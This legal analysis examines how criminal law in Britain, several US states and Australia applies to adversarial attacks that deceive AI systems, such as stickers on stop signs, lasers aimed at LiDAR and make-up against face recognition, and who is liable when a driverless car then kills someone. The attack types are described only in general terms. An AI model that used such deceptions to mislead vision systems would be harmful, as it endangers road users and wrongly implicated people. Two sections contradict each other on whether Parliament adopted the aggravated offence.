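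Accounts of the case conflict on whether the poker machine was a "protected computer". Orrick and Proskauer report that the magistrate did not consider it one, because it stood alone and had no connection to interstate commerce. Calo and colleagues, citing an order from 2015, write that the court accepted that it was. The disagreement hardly matters for a robotaxi, which is connected to its operator. More importantly, *Kane* carries little weight as a precedent. The government dropped the CFAA charges in the spring of 2013 and the remaining charges that November, so no appeal court examined the reasoning.

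In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held by six votes to three that a police officer who searched a police database to sell the information had not "exceeded authorized access". That phrase covers people who obtain information from parts of a computer that are off limits to them, not people who misuse access they already have. Siva Kumar and colleagues had predicted a narrow reading like this.

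The stop-sign case depends on the damage offence, so *Van Buren* doesn't decide it. But the majority described damage under the Act in terms of technological harm, such as corrupted files, and a defence lawyer would certainly quote that. A CFAA charge over a sticker therefore looks weak. A charge over a laser has better support, and the Act plainly covers someone who breaks into a car's software to study it. Siva Kumar and colleagues also thought poisoning a model's training data would probably count as damage, so an attacker's preparations may be easier to prosecute than the deception.

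### A sticker on a British road sign

In *Automated Vehicles* (2022), the Law Commission and Scottish Law Commission, which advise on law reform, concluded that most conceivable forms of interference with automated vehicles were already crimes. The most important offence for physical attacks is in section 22A of the Road Traffic Act 1988, which covers England and Wales and applies whether or not a computer is involved.

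A person commits this offence if, intentionally and without lawful authority or reasonable cause, they cause anything to be on or over a road, interfere with a vehicle, or interfere "directly or indirectly" with traffic equipment, including signs. It must also be obvious to a reasonable person that the act would be dangerous, meaning that it could injure someone or seriously damage property. In their full report, the Law Commission of England and Wales and the Scottish Law Commission give defacing signs, blocking sensors and confusing LiDAR with lasers as examples, provided the danger is obvious.

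Under the Act, the reasonable person is treated as knowing whatever the accused knew. Someone who puts stickers on a stop sign after reading that the pattern makes a certain car miss stop signs therefore can't argue that most people would see no danger because any driver can still read the sign. An art student who puts up the same stickers without knowing their effect can probably make that argument.

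A low success rate wouldn't necessarily help the defence, because a sticker stays in place while many cars pass. Suppose 1,000 cars pass it, five of them act on signs automatically, and the attack has a 7% chance of working on each of those five, roughly the average from the test of four production cars. The chance of deceiving at least one is then about 30% (1 − 0.93⁵), though whether that puts anyone in danger depends on the junction.

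The tampering offence, in section 25 of the same Act, is narrower. It applies throughout Great Britain to anyone who gets on to a motor vehicle, or tampers with its brake or another part of its "mechanism", without lawful authority or reasonable cause. The vehicle must be on a road or in a council car park. The old text did not make clear whether the mechanism included sensors and software. Under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, it includes equipment "in or on the vehicle" that allows or helps something other than a person in the vehicle to control its motion, and any software or data stored in that equipment. This change took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Sections 55 and 56 of Automated Vehicles Act entered into force*.

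Putting a sticker on a road sign is not a tampering offence, even under the wider definition, because the sign is not in or on a vehicle. The commissions had considered extending tampering to the infrastructure that vehicles rely on, and most of those they consulted favoured this. In the responses published by the Scottish Law Commission, the insurer DLG wanted the offence to cover signs that a human can still understand but a vehicle can't read. Transport for London worried about vehicles blindly following a temporary sign that someone has interfered with.

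The commissions decided that the extension was unnecessary because section 22A and the law on criminal damage already covered almost everything. They found an exception, splashing mud on a road sign, but considered it too minor for a new crime. That reasoning depends on minor acts having minor effects, which is less certain when a car, rather than a driver, reads the sign. Section 22A might still apply if the person knew how a car would respond to the muddy sign.

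The choice of offence also affects the sentence. At the time of the consultation, the maximum was seven years in prison under section 22A and a £1,000 fine for tampering.

### Harder cases in Britain

The Computer Misuse Act 1990 covers unauthorised access to a computer. It also covers unauthorised acts by someone who intends to impair a computer's operation or the reliability of its data, or is reckless about doing so. If such an act creates a significant risk of serious harm, the maximum sentence in the most serious cases is life imprisonment. The commissions discussed the Act mainly in connection with hacking, but its wording is broader than the CFAA's because it requires only an "unauthorised act in relation to a computer", not a transmission.

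*DPP v Lennon* (2006) suggests how a prosecutor might use it. A teenager had sent a former employer about five million emails. The High Court held that the company had consented to receive emails by setting up its server for them, but not to receive emails sent to disrupt the system. A prosecutor could argue that a car's owner similarly consents to the camera recording road signs, but not patterns meant to deceive it. This would stretch a case about email a long way, and a prosecutor would have little reason to try it when section 22A is available.

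The table compares the three offences. The commissions directly support the section 22A entries for signs, sensors and lasers. The other entries are inferences from the wording, so they are less certain.

| Conduct | Section 22A, if obviously dangerous | Tampering | Computer Misuse Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stickers on a road sign | Yes | No | Doubtful |
| Film over a car's sensor | Yes | Yes | Arguable |
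| Laser fired at a LiDAR | Yes | Arguable | Arguable |
| Deceptive image on a roadside billboard | Arguable | No | Doubtful |
| Unauthorised change to a car's software | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The billboard is the most difficult case. Ma and colleagues argued that their logo-like images would break no traffic regulations. That claim is too confident under section 22A if the image is on the back of a van, because the driver has caused something to be on a road. But a billboard in a field beside the road is not on or over the road, and nobody has touched a real sign, so the prosecution would have to argue that displaying a picture interferes with the car. If shining a laser at a sensor is interference, displaying a computed image to it may be too, though a court would want a way to distinguish this from an advertisement that happens to confuse a car.

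Criminal damage can be temporary, and an English court has applied the offence to water-soluble paint on a pavement. Another court held that spit on a raincoat was too easy to remove to count as damage. McAfee's strip of tape falls somewhere between the two. The Laser Misuse (Vehicles) Act 2018 applies only if the beam dazzles or distracts a person in control of the vehicle, or is likely to. The commissions point out that it therefore doesn't protect a vehicle with nobody in control. Section 22A does cover a laser attack on an empty robotaxi.

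Section 22A doesn't extend to Scotland, where similar acts can be prosecuted under the common-law offence of culpable and reckless conduct. In one Scottish case, smoke from a farmer's burning field drifted across a road. One vehicle stopped, and another ran into it and pushed it down an embankment. The court convicted the farmer, who had lit the fire for a legitimate purpose but had done nothing about the smoke. The same reasoning could apply to someone who makes a car stop suddenly in traffic.

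### The aggravated offence that Britain left out

The commissions also recommended a more serious offence for England and Wales, covering interference under section 22A that leads an automated vehicle to kill or seriously injure someone. The prosecution would have had to prove only that the accused intended to interfere, not that they intended or foresaw the harm. More than nine in ten respondents supported the offence. Without it, prosecutors would have to rely on manslaughter, which applies only if someone dies and whose fit with section 22A is disputed.

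Some of those consulted objected. Five AI, a company developing driverless cars, thought the charge too serious for acts as minor as scuffing a white line, unless the person also had a guilty state of mind about the consequences. The consultancy Nova Modus thought it unfair to punish interference with automated vehicles more severely than the same interference with ordinary ones. The commissions saw merit in Nova Modus's point and urged the government to consider covering both kinds of vehicle.

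Parliament does not appear to have adopted the proposal. The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 contains an aggravated offence for death or serious injury, but it applies where someone withheld safety information or gave false information, for instance when a company hides a fault from the regulator. A person who defaces a sign and leaves a cyclist paralysed would still face a maximum of seven years in prison under section 22A, unless prosecutors could prove a general offence of violence.

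### Signs and plates in American states, and Australia's plans

California has long had an offence close to the one Britain left out. Section 21464 of its Vehicle Code prohibits anyone without lawful authority from defacing an official traffic sign or attaching any material to it, and the penalties rise if a wilful violation injures or kills someone. The prosecution doesn't have to show that the sticker was dangerous in itself or that it deceived anything. The founder in Calo and colleagues' example would therefore be guilty in California without any argument about "transmission".

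The next section of the same code prohibits unofficial signs, in view of a highway, that imitate or resemble an official one or attempt to direct traffic. This seems to cover a poster that orders a car to turn left. It is less clear whether it covers an image that only a machine takes for a stop sign, because the law doesn't specify who must see the resemblance. In the survey by Ma and colleagues, most people took an earlier method's images for road signs, so displaying those would be easier to prosecute than displaying newer images that work better on cars.

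Newer laws on driverless cars tend to deal with the company rather than a person who tricks the car into breaking a traffic rule. Since July 2026, for example, police in California have been able to issue a notice to the manufacturer when its driverless car commits a traffic violation.

Number-plate laws come closer to prohibiting the deception of a machine. California prohibits altering a plate to avoid electronic capture by the police. In October 2025, Florida made it a misdemeanour to knowingly attach material on or around a plate that interferes with its legibility or detectability, or with the ability to record its details. The printed border tested by Kalidasu and Ganapathy leaves the plate unaltered, so it may fall outside California's rule. Florida's law covers material around the plate, but the defence could argue that the camera recorded all the details and only the software misread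 them.

Australia may eventually have a national offence. In *How people will interact with an Automated Driving System*, the National Transport Commission proposes that a future safety law for automated vehicles include third-party interference offences. It mentions unauthorised physical or software changes "to the vehicle". An offence with that wording would have the same limitation as the British tampering offence. *Insights on autonomous vehicles in Australia* (2025), a briefing by the law firm HSF Kramer, lists manipulation of sensor data among the dangers, but the law was still forthcoming when the briefing was published.

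### Deceiving the police through a machine

In England and Wales, someone who tries to get an innocent person arrested can be guilty of perverting the course of justice, which carries a maximum sentence of life imprisonment. The prosecution must prove that the accused did something that tended to pervert the course of justice and intended to pervert it. The plan doesn't have to succeed or involve a spoken or written lie. In *R v Vreones* (1891), the accused had tampered with samples of wheat meant for an arbitration, and the court upheld the conviction although nobody had used the samples as evidence.

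*Vreones* is a good model for cases where someone plants a false match. A doctored photograph sent to detectives, or a realistic mask worn to a robbery so that police will arrest the person it depicts, is false physical evidence, even if software examines it before a detective does. But the prosecution may struggle to prove that the attacker meant to implicate someone. A person who wears a disguise only to avoid recognition may happen to put a stranger at the top of the candidate list without meaning to implicate them.

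False-report offences fit less well. Under the Criminal Law Act 1967, it is an offence to waste police time by knowingly making a false report "to any person". An anonymous email to detectives claiming a face match would count if the sender knew it was false. But someone who holds up an object designed to trigger a school's gun detector has not reported anything to anyone. The detector sends the alert, and the staff who pass it on believe it is real. The Model Penal Code, a draft on which many US states based their laws, has a similar limit, since its offence of falsely incriminating someone involves giving false information to a law enforcement officer.

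The Model Penal Code also makes it an offence to tamper with evidence, which includes making or presenting a false "record, document or thing" to mislead a public servant in an investigation. This would cover forging an identity card with a computer-generated face, if the forger believed that an investigation was under way or about to start. It may not cover a fraudster who uses the card at a bank and hopes that no investigation will begin, though the fraudster would be guilty of other crimes.

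In English law, false imprisonment means unlawfully restricting someone's freedom of movement, either intentionally or recklessly. It might apply if an attacker diverted a taxi and trapped the passenger inside. But in a face recognition case, the police restrain the person, and the arrest may be lawful if the officer had reasonable grounds for suspicion. Perverting the course of justice would be a simpler charge against the attacker, because it doesn't require an arrest, let alone an unlawful one.

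### How large the legal gap is

The gap that Calo and colleagues identified is mainly in anti-hacking law. They compared adversarial attacks with the CFAA and similar laws, but not with rules on road signs, evidence or theft. In their examples, the shoplifter is guilty of theft whatever she did to the camera, and the founder broke the law on traffic signs before any car arrived, at least in a state with a rule like California's.

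An earlier case gives some reason to worry that ordinary offences will not be adequate. Prosecutors thought forgery covered two men who had entered British Telecom's Prestel service with other people's passwords. The men were convicted, but the Court of Appeal quashed the convictions because the forgery law did not fit what they had done, and the House of Lords upheld that decision in 1988. Parliament passed the Computer Misuse Act two years later.

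British legislators have also dealt with deceived machines without creating a general offence. English courts once held that only a person could be deceived, which made it hard to prosecute people who cheated a machine. Under the Fraud Act 2006, a false representation counts even if someone submits it to a device that responds without human involvement. A driver who tricks a toll camera into billing the owner of another number plate could therefore be guilty of fraud. Fraud requires an intention to gain or to cause loss in money or property, so it doesn't cover someone who only wants an enemy arrested.

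Parliament could use the same technique to extend the false-report offence to reports that a person causes a machine to make. This small change would cover the false gun alert, probably the most dangerous act that the existing wording misses. Section 22A could cover the roadside billboard if Parliament specified that interference with a vehicle includes deliberately deceiving its sensors. Both changes would keep the existing requirements of knowledge or danger.

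A broad new crime of deceiving a machine would be much harder to justify. Calo and colleagues feared that prosecutors would exploit vague boundaries, as they could under the CFAA. If defacing a stop sign counts as damaging a computer, it is hard to explain why wearing make-up to fool a camera does not. Physical harm alone can't separate the two, because tricking a car doesn't always hurt anyone. For some government computers, the CFAA requires no harm beyond the damage itself, so Calo and colleagues warned that a traveller who wears make-up to avoid recognition by airport security cameras might be committing a federal crime.

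They thought most people would regard avoiding face recognition as a reasonable way to protect privacy. Section 22A fits that view, because it doesn't cover make-up that endangers nobody on the road. Perverting the course of justice doesn't cover it either, since a person who simply doesn't want to be tracked doesn't intend to disrupt a case. Number plates are different because drivers must display them so that others can identify the car, whereas people generally have no duty to keep their faces readable by software.

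The CFAA also punishes attempts, which raises a similar problem. Calo and colleagues asked whether someone who defaces a stop sign attempts to attack every passing car, including those with human drivers. They asked the same about a person who wears anti-surveillance make-up all day in many places. If a prosecutor counted each camera as a separate attempt, one walk through a city could lead to dozens of charges.

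### Researchers

Researchers are currently the people most likely to carry out these attacks, and the CFAA has no exemption for them, although US copyright law has one for good-faith encryption research. Siva Kumar and colleagues argued that a broad reading of the CFAA would mostly deter researchers, because criminals ignore terms of service. They cited *Sandvig v. Barr* (2020), in which a federal court found that academics would not commit a crime under the Act by breaching websites' terms of service for their research.

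In May 2022, the US Department of Justice told federal prosecutors not to bring CFAA charges over good-faith security research. The policy covers people who access a computer solely to test, investigate or correct a security flaw, in a way designed to avoid harming the public. The department can withdraw the policy, which doesn't bind state prosecutors, and companies can still sue under the CFAA. Calo and colleagues had asked for an exemption in the law itself, covering tests of an AI system's safety, bias and privacy as well as its security.

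An exemption from anti-hacking law would not protect a team that put stickers on a public stop sign. In England, the team could argue under section 22A that research is a "reasonable cause", but a court might well disagree if ordinary traffic was using the junction. The engineers at Harman avoided the problem by testing their altered signs on a track. Researchers studying how cars behave in real traffic would need the road authority's permission and a way to keep other drivers safe.

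## Who is guilty of the harm that follows

In England, someone who puts stickers on a stop sign may commit an offence before any car arrives. If a person then dies, prosecutors also have to decide who is to blame for the death.

Suppose a man puts a few stickers on a stop sign at a junction in an English town, in a pattern computed to make driverless cars misread it. People can still read the sign, but the next morning a driverless car fails to recognise it, crosses the junction without stopping and kills a cyclist. The man caused the error deliberately, the person in the car did nothing, and the manufacturer sold a car that could miss a stop sign because of a few stickers.

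### Whether the stickers caused the death

The prosecution has to show that the cyclist would have lived if the man had left the sign alone. Automated cars sometimes miss clean signs too. Let b be the chance that the car misses the clean sign, and a the chance that it misses the altered one. If the stickers never help the car, the share of misses that they cause is

(a − b) / a.

With a at 7% and b at 0.1%, the share is about 99%. If the car already missed 5% of clean signs like this one, the share would fall to 29%, and the man would have a good defence to any charge that requires proof that he caused the death.

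Even 99% is only an average over many misses, so a replay would be better evidence. Engineers could take the images the car recorded, remove the stickers digitally, and run the same version of the software on the original and edited images. If the software detects the clean sign in time but not the altered one, there is little doubt that the stickers caused the miss.

The stickers don't have to be the only cause. English courts require a more than trivial contribution, so the man may be guilty even if the cyclist had no lights or the manufacturer had ignored a known weakness.

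A later act by someone else can break the chain of causation between conduct and harm if it is free, deliberate and informed. In *R v Kennedy (No 2)* (2007), the House of Lords quashed the manslaughter conviction of a man who had prepared heroin for another adult, because that adult had freely chosen to inject it. A car's software makes no free choice when it processes an image that an attacker has arranged, so its response does not break the chain under this rule.

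An event that nobody could reasonably have foreseen can also break the chain, so it matters how precisely the man had to foresee the crash. Giannini and Kwik (2023), in *Negligence Failures and Negligence Fixes*, distinguish between foreseeing a specific death, a type of harm such as hitting a pedestrian, and a vague chance that something will go wrong. They point to *R v A* (2020), in which a vehicle hit a car stopped on a motorway's hard shoulder. The Court of Appeal held that the general type of collision had to be foreseeable, not its exact form. On that test, the man didn't need to foresee this cyclist, only a collision at the junction, which is the obvious danger of hiding a stop sign.

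### A British offence that fits the example

Contrary to the previous section, Parliament adopted the aggravated offence that the law commissions proposed. Section 54 of the Automated Vehicles Act 2024 adds it to the Road Traffic Act 1988 as section 22B, with a maximum sentence of 14 years.

The prosecution must prove that the man committed the existing offence of endangering road users under section 22A, that this caused an authorised automated vehicle to commit a "traffic infraction", and that the infraction killed or seriously injured someone else. As the commissions had proposed, he need not have foreseen the death. According to the government's explanatory notes, *Commentary on provisions of Act* (2024), a vehicle commits an infraction if it does something that would be an offence, or lead to a penalty charge, if a human did it, which should include driving past a stop sign.

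The offence fits phantom obstacles less well. If a laser makes a car brake and a van hits it from behind, the prosecution must show that a human who braked like that would have committed an offence, such as careless driving. That may be difficult if the car slowed down gently.

The offence may not yet be in force, as an undated copy of the 2024 Act on the government's legislation website marks section 54 as "prospective". In any case, section 22B applies only to infractions by authorised vehicles, and the authorisation scheme is expected in the second half of 2027, according to *UK government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles*, a 2026 summary by the law firm CMS. The rest of this example assumes that the scheme is running. Like section 22A, section 22B doesn't extend to Scotland.

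### Why the car is a tool

English law treats someone who commits a crime through an unwitting person as the real offender. In *R v Michael* (1840), a mother gave her baby's nurse poison and said it was medicine for the baby. The nurse left it on a mantelpiece, and a small child gave it to the baby. The mother was guilty of murder because the child was her innocent agent.

Some legal scholars would treat AI systems similarly. *Artificial Intelligence Crime* (King, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2019) describes a model called perpetration-by-another, in which the machine is an instrument and the person who orchestrates the offence is the perpetrator. In the literature it reviews, the possible perpetrators are programmers, manufacturers and users. The man with the stickers is none of these, but the model fits him well because he used the car's predictable response to cause the harm.

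But prosecutors don't need innocent agency to convict him. An innocent agent is a person who would be guilty if they knew the facts, and no court can convict a car, whatever data it holds. The Model Penal Code likewise refers to an "innocent or irresponsible person". The car is more like a boulder someone rolls down a hill. The man is responsible for setting the events in motion, even though he doesn't own the car and its software is complicated.

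The distinction matters for offences that only a driver can commit. In *Thornton v Mitchell* (1940), a bus conductor signalled that it was safe to reverse, and the bus hit two pedestrians. The driver was not guilty of careless driving, so the court held that the conductor could not be guilty of helping him commit that offence. The man's stickers resemble the conductor's signal. He has not driven the car, so he has not committed dangerous driving, and prosecutors would have to rely on section 22B or a homicide charge. Someone who used a system like JackZebra to steer another car through several junctions would be a harder case, because that is much closer to driving.

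### What the attacker wanted and foresaw

Most attacks on an unfamiliar car fail, but an attacker who wants to kill someone still intends to kill, just as a person who shoots at someone from a great distance can intend to kill even if the shot will probably miss.

If he didn't want anyone to die, the odds matter much more. Suppose 1,000 automated cars pass the sign before anyone removes the stickers. Each has an independent 7% chance of missing it, and one miss in 1,000 kills someone. About 70 cars will miss the sign, so the man can be practically certain of causing errors. The chance of at least one death, however, is only

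1 − (1 − 0.07 × 0.001)¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 7%.

Under *R v Woollin* (1998), an English jury may infer that someone intended a result they didn't want only if it was virtually certain and they knew this. A 7% chance is far too low for that, but it is a serious risk to take for a prank, so the man was reckless if he was aware of it.

He may be guilty of manslaughter even if he never thought about the risk. In *DPP v Newbury* (1976), two boys pushed a piece of paving stone from a bridge on to a train and killed the guard. The House of Lords upheld their convictions without requiring proof that they had foreseen any harm. It was enough that they deliberately committed an unlawful act that sober and reasonable people would recognise as dangerous. In the man's case, the unlawful act could be criminal damage to the sign. As under section 22A, it is harder to establish that the danger was obvious, and again it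 would count against him if he knew what the stickers do to cars.

Suppose instead that the attacker wanted to kill the car's passenger and never thought about cyclists. It makes no difference to a murder charge if a cyclist dies instead. In *R v Latimer* (1886), a man swung a belt at one person and injured another, and the court treated his intention to hurt the first as an intention to hurt the second. But intention doesn't transfer between different kinds of harm, so if the attacker meant only to wreck a competitor's car, that doesn't count as an intention to kill.

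Suppose the car stops correctly because its map already records the sign. The man may still be guilty of attempted murder if he meant to kill, since under the Criminal Attempts Act 1981 it is no defence that the plan could not have worked. He must have done something "more than merely preparatory", which probably includes putting the stickers on the sign but not designing them at home. Neither recklessness nor an intention to cause serious injury is enough for attempted murder, although that intention would be enough for murder if the victim died.

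The table shows the most serious likely charges in England, assuming prosecutors can prove causation. The entries are inferences from general principles, because no court has decided such a case.

| The man's state of mind | If the cyclist dies | If nobody is hurt |
|---|---|---|
| Wanted to kill someone | Murder | Attempted murder |
| Wanted to injure someone seriously | Murder | Attempt to cause grievous bodily harm |
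| Saw the risk and ignored it | Manslaughter or section 22B | Section 22A |
| Missed a risk that was obvious | Section 22B, possibly manslaughter | Section 22A |
| Missed a risk that was not obvious | Criminal damage, if any | Criminal damage, if any |

### The person in the car

The person's legal position depends on the vehicle. In a Level 2 car, the human is still the driver and could be guilty of careless driving for failing to notice the junction. In a taxi without controls, a passenger has no driving duties.

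The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 creates a role between these two, the user-in-charge, who is a person in an authorised vehicle with its self-driving feature switched on who could take control but is not doing so. Under section 47, the user-in-charge commits no offence arising from the way the vehicle is driven. If the car drives past the altered stop sign and kills the cyclist, they are not guilty of causing death by careless driving, even if they were reading a newspaper.

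The protection can continue briefly after the person takes over. Suppose the car crosses the junction and the user-in-charge grabs the wheel half a second before the collision. They remain protected if the death results from what the car had already done, unless it also results from their driving worse than a careful and competent driver would have in that situation.

The user-in-charge loses this immunity if the car asks them to take control and the time allowed runs out. An attack could trigger such a request, for instance if a laser blinds a sensor and the software detects the fault. If the user-in-charge ignores the request, they can be liable for what happens afterwards, but they keep their immunity if the offence results from the car failing to behave as the rules require when nobody responds.

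Under a separate exception, the user-in-charge loses the immunity if the self-driving feature is running outside its authorised places or conditions because they deliberately interfered with the vehicle's equipment or knew that someone else had. This exception does not cover a stranger's stickers on a road sign, since the sign is not part of the vehicle and the feature is running where it should. It would not apply even if the user-in-charge had put up the stickers, but the immunity should not protect them from a charge of defacing the sign, which has nothing to do with how the car was driven.

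The Act also creates an offence for a user-in-charge who switches on the feature when it would be obvious to a careful user that the vehicle's state makes doing so dangerous. A user-in-charge who saw that someone had stuck a light-bending film over the camera but switched on the feature anyway could be guilty. The maximum sentence is two years in prison, or life if the vehicle's dangerous state causes a death.

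Giannini and Kwik give a good reason not to simply blame the person behind the wheel. People are poor at supervising a machine that rarely fails, and someone who must suddenly take over may need several seconds to understand the situation. At 30 mph, a car travels 40 metres in three seconds, so a person with a legal duty to intervene may be unable to do so in time.

### The manufacturer and its engineers

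The case against an engineer who deliberately programmed a car to ignore stop signs would be straightforward. Negligence is harder to prove. In England, gross negligence manslaughter requires a serious breach of a duty of care that causes a death, and the breach must have carried a serious and obvious risk of death.

Giannini and Kwik use the term "negligence failures" for cases in which it is hard to identify anyone to blame under the usual tests of negligence. An engineer may know that a neural network will sometimes fail but not when or how. If this general awareness were enough for guilt, engineers would be liable for nearly every accident, since all machines sometimes fail. But altered signs are now a specific, published danger, so a manufacturer can't plausibly claim that nobody could have foreseen them. It may still argue that it could not have foreseen the particular pattern used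 or that no reliable defence existed.

*Automated Vehicles: Statement of Safety Principles Consultation* (2026), published by the British government, cites research by Waymo that found 85% fewer serious-injury crashes than with human drivers over 56.7 million miles. Such a record makes it reasonable to put self-driving cars on the road, but it would not excuse a manager who had rejected a cheap fix for a known problem.

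Engineers may also have an incentive not to look for problems. The legal scholar Rebecca Williams, quoted by Giannini and Kwik and also by King and colleagues, warned that the less people know about what a system is doing, the more easily they can deny liability. *R v Rose* (2017) suggests she was right to worry. An optometrist had failed to examine images that would have revealed a boy's fatal condition. The Court of Appeal quashed her manslaughter conviction because the risk of death had to be obvious from what she knew, not from what a proper examination would have told her. An engineer who never tests a car against altered signs could make the same argument.

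Even if someone was clearly negligent, it may be hard to say who. Giannini and Kwik imagine a crash caused jointly by mischievous data labellers, a programmer's oversight, lazy quality control, a faulty sensor and a board seeking quick profit. The Corporate Manslaughter and Corporate Homicide Act 2007 partly addresses this. A court can convict a company over a gross failure in how it organised its activities without identifying one guilty employee, provided senior management played a substantial part in the failure.

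The manufacturer's best defence may be that the attacker broke the chain between its negligence and the death, because he made a free and deliberate decision to deface the sign after the company had been negligent. Prosecutors could reply that the company had a duty to guard against exactly this kind of act. In *Empress Car* (1998), the House of Lords held a company liable for polluting a river after an unknown person had opened the tap on its diesel tank, because vandalism is an ordinary fact of life. But in *Kennedy* the same court limited that reasoning to the context of pollution, so it offers prosecutors little help in a manslaughter case.

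### Concealing a known weakness

Under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, each authorised vehicle has a company responsible for it, called the authorised self-driving entity. If the vehicle drives past a stop sign, the government can order the company to prevent similar infractions, compensate road users or pay a penalty, but these are civil measures. Simon Lightwood, a transport minister quoted by TaxiPoint, said new legal entities would "take liability when a vehicle is driving itself", but this is only partly true of criminal liability.

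The Act's main criminal offences for such companies are giving the government false or misleading safety information and failing to provide safety information that the rules or an official notice require. Information is covered if it would affect a reasonable observer's view of how safely the vehicle is likely to travel. The maximum sentence is five years.

Suppose the manufacturer is also the responsible company, and its engineers had found that similar stickers hid stop signs from the car. The rules required the company to report the test, but it left out the result. If the result would have revealed a heightened risk of this kind of crash, the company could be guilty of the aggravated offence, which carries up to 14 years in prison for an individual. The prosecution does not have to prove that the report would have prevented the death, but the company has a defence if it shows that the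 omission no longer significantly affected the risk by the time of the crash.

Individuals can be guilty as well as the company. The company may have to nominate someone to be responsible for the information, and that person also commits the basic offence unless they took all reasonable precautions. A senior manager is guilty if they consented to the offence or connived in it. Anyone, including a junior engineer, commits an offence if they destroy or alter required safety information to stop the government getting an accurate account.

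These offences are much more effective at punishing a company for hiding what it knew than for failing to find out. A company that never ran the test has no result to hide, so its liability may depend on whether the rules required the test. The Department for Transport's *Statement of Safety Principles Call for Evidence* set a target of having the detailed regulations in place by the second half of 2027.

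### What security rules imply about reasonable care

UN Regulation 155, which took effect in January 2021, requires manufacturers to assess cyber risks to each type of vehicle, reduce them and keep monitoring for attacks after sale. The EU applied it to new types of car from July 2022 and to all new cars from July 2024. Its list of threats includes manipulating the information a sensor collects, but the example it gives is a magnet near a gearbox sensor. A manufacturer could argue that stickers on a road sign are not a threat to the car's electronics. That argument gets weaker each time someone publishes another attack, because manufacturers also have a broader duty to look for risks.

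Article 15 of the EU's AI Act more explicitly requires high-risk AI systems to have, where appropriate, measures against "inputs designed to cause the AI model to make a mistake". But Article 2 excludes vehicles covered by EU type-approval law from most of the Act, so Article 15 doesn't bind their manufacturers directly. Instead, the European Commission must take such requirements into account when it writes new vehicle rules.

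Article 15 does cover software that police use to identify people from a distance. Its duties were due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them until December 2027 at the latest. A lawyer relying on the article would have to check which date applies to the system in question.

The draft British principles instead hold vehicles to the standard of a careful and competent human driver and require them to obey signs. A careful human would have read the altered stop sign, so by this standard the car drove badly, regardless of how the stickers affected its software. However, other rules cover cyber security, and the principles are mainly meant to guide decisions on authorisation. A proposed UN regulation on automated driving uses a similar standard and, if adopted, should take effect in early 2027.

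None of these rules makes a careless engineer guilty of manslaughter. A breach can be evidence of negligence, and compliance can be evidence of reasonable care, but neither is conclusive. A manufacturer that passed every required test could still be negligent if it ignored warnings about a specific adversarial pattern.

### A disguise and the wrong arrest

Suppose a robber wears a disguise, and police run the face from the shop's security camera through recognition software, which matches it to a stranger. Force policy requires detectives to corroborate the match, but an officer arrests the stranger without checking anything.

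If the robber wore a realistic mask of the stranger's face, the disguise clearly caused the match. If the robber used make-up to avoid recognition, causation depends on whether the gallery contains the robber's own record. If it does, that record would probably have topped the list without the make-up, so the make-up put the stranger there. If it doesn't, a stranger would probably have topped the list anyway, and it may be impossible to show that the make-up changed which stranger it was.

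The officer chose to make the arrest, but on false information. In *R v Pagett* (1983), a man used a girl as a shield and fired at police, who fired back and killed her. The court held that their reaction did not break the chain of causation between his conduct and her death. An arrest in response to a planted match is similar in one respect, because the officer is reacting to a situation the offender created.

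Skipping the checks is more like poor medical treatment after an assault. In *R v Cheshire* (1991), the Court of Appeal upheld a murder conviction although the hospital might have treated the gunshot victim negligently. Such negligence breaks the chain of causation only if it is so independent of the original act, and so powerful in causing the death, that the original act becomes insignificant. A missed alibi check would probably not meet that test, especially since American police have repeatedly made the same mistake. But if the officer arrested the stranger after seeing proof that he had been in another city, the officer would have known the truth, and the robber would have a good argument that the arrest broke the chain.

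Two civil cases show that liability can depend on whether the police made their own judgment. In *Davidson v Chief Constable of North Wales* (1994), a store detective who had mistakenly reported a theft was not liable for false imprisonment, because the police had made their own decision to arrest. In *Martin v Watson* (1995), a woman who had made a false accusation was liable for malicious prosecution, because only she knew the facts and the police could not judge them independently. A planted match is closer to *Martin* if detectives could not have discovered the deception, and closer to *Davidson* if a phone call would have revealed it.

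The officer's mistake matters much less if the charge is perverting the course of justice. A robber who wore the mask to frame the stranger could be guilty even if the software found no match. If the robber wore make-up only to escape, prosecutors might instead try to show recklessness about false imprisonment. They would have to prove that the robber realised the police might detain someone else unlawfully, which few people who put on a disguise are likely to have considered.

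### Whether AI leaves a responsibility gap

Some scholars argue that AI will cause harm for which courts can't fairly convict anyone. King and colleagues explain that a human may have the guilty mind while the machine performs the act. In other cases, no human may have known what the machine would do. Lowering the mental threshold for guilt could make it easier to convict someone, but the punishment might then be too light for the harm to the victim and still too heavy for what the defendant did wrong.

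Criminals could also exploit the separation. Hayward and Maas (2026), in *Inteligência Artificial e Crime*, a Portuguese translation of their 2020 article, warn that someone could use an AI system as a shield or a supposedly independent intermediary. Their example is an artists' program that bought random goods on the dark web, including illegal drugs. A translator's note says the Swiss authorities dropped the charges after three months. Maras (2026), in *AI crime*, likewise expects that it will be difficult to establish who is accountable for crimes by autonomous systems.

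These arguments are much weaker when someone deliberately deceives a machine. The man with the stickers performed the act himself, and if he wanted a crash, he also had the guilty mind. Giannini and Kwik accept that deliberate misuse creates no "inherent responsibility gap", though intention may be hard to prove. They were discussing people who commit crimes with AI, but the same reasoning applies to someone who tricks another person's car. Hayward and Maas classify altered road signs as crimes "on" AI, and their doubts about guilt mainly concern crimes "by" AI.

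Even an identifiable attacker can be guilty only of harm that they foresaw or should have foreseen. If an art student innocently puts up a pattern that hides the sign, perhaps nobody is guilty of the cyclist's death. Criminal law treated some deaths as accidents long before AI. It is more troubling that an attacker's guilt may let a negligent manufacturer escape liability. Courts could reduce that risk by holding that a foreseeable attack doesn't break the chain of causation if the company had a duty to guard against it.

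### Proving that an attack happened

If the man removes his stickers after the crash, the car's stored images may be the only record of them. Investigators need those images from the company, along with the version of the software the car was running, since a later update might recognise the altered sign and make the attack look harmless.

The 2024 Act lets the government demand such data from the responsible company and get a warrant to search its premises. The purposes the Act lists for these powers all concern the company and its vehicles, not the prosecution of a stranger, so police would probably have to use their ordinary powers to build a case against the man. Special inspectors can also examine a vehicle and its data after a crash, but according to *Commentary on provisions of Act*, their job is to improve safety, not to establish blame.

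The attacker's intent may be easier to prove when the attack was computed than when it was crude. A strip of tape could be thoughtless vandalism. Laptop files showing that someone tested hundreds of patterns until a car's software missed a stop sign are strong evidence of purpose, though they don't prove a wish to kill.

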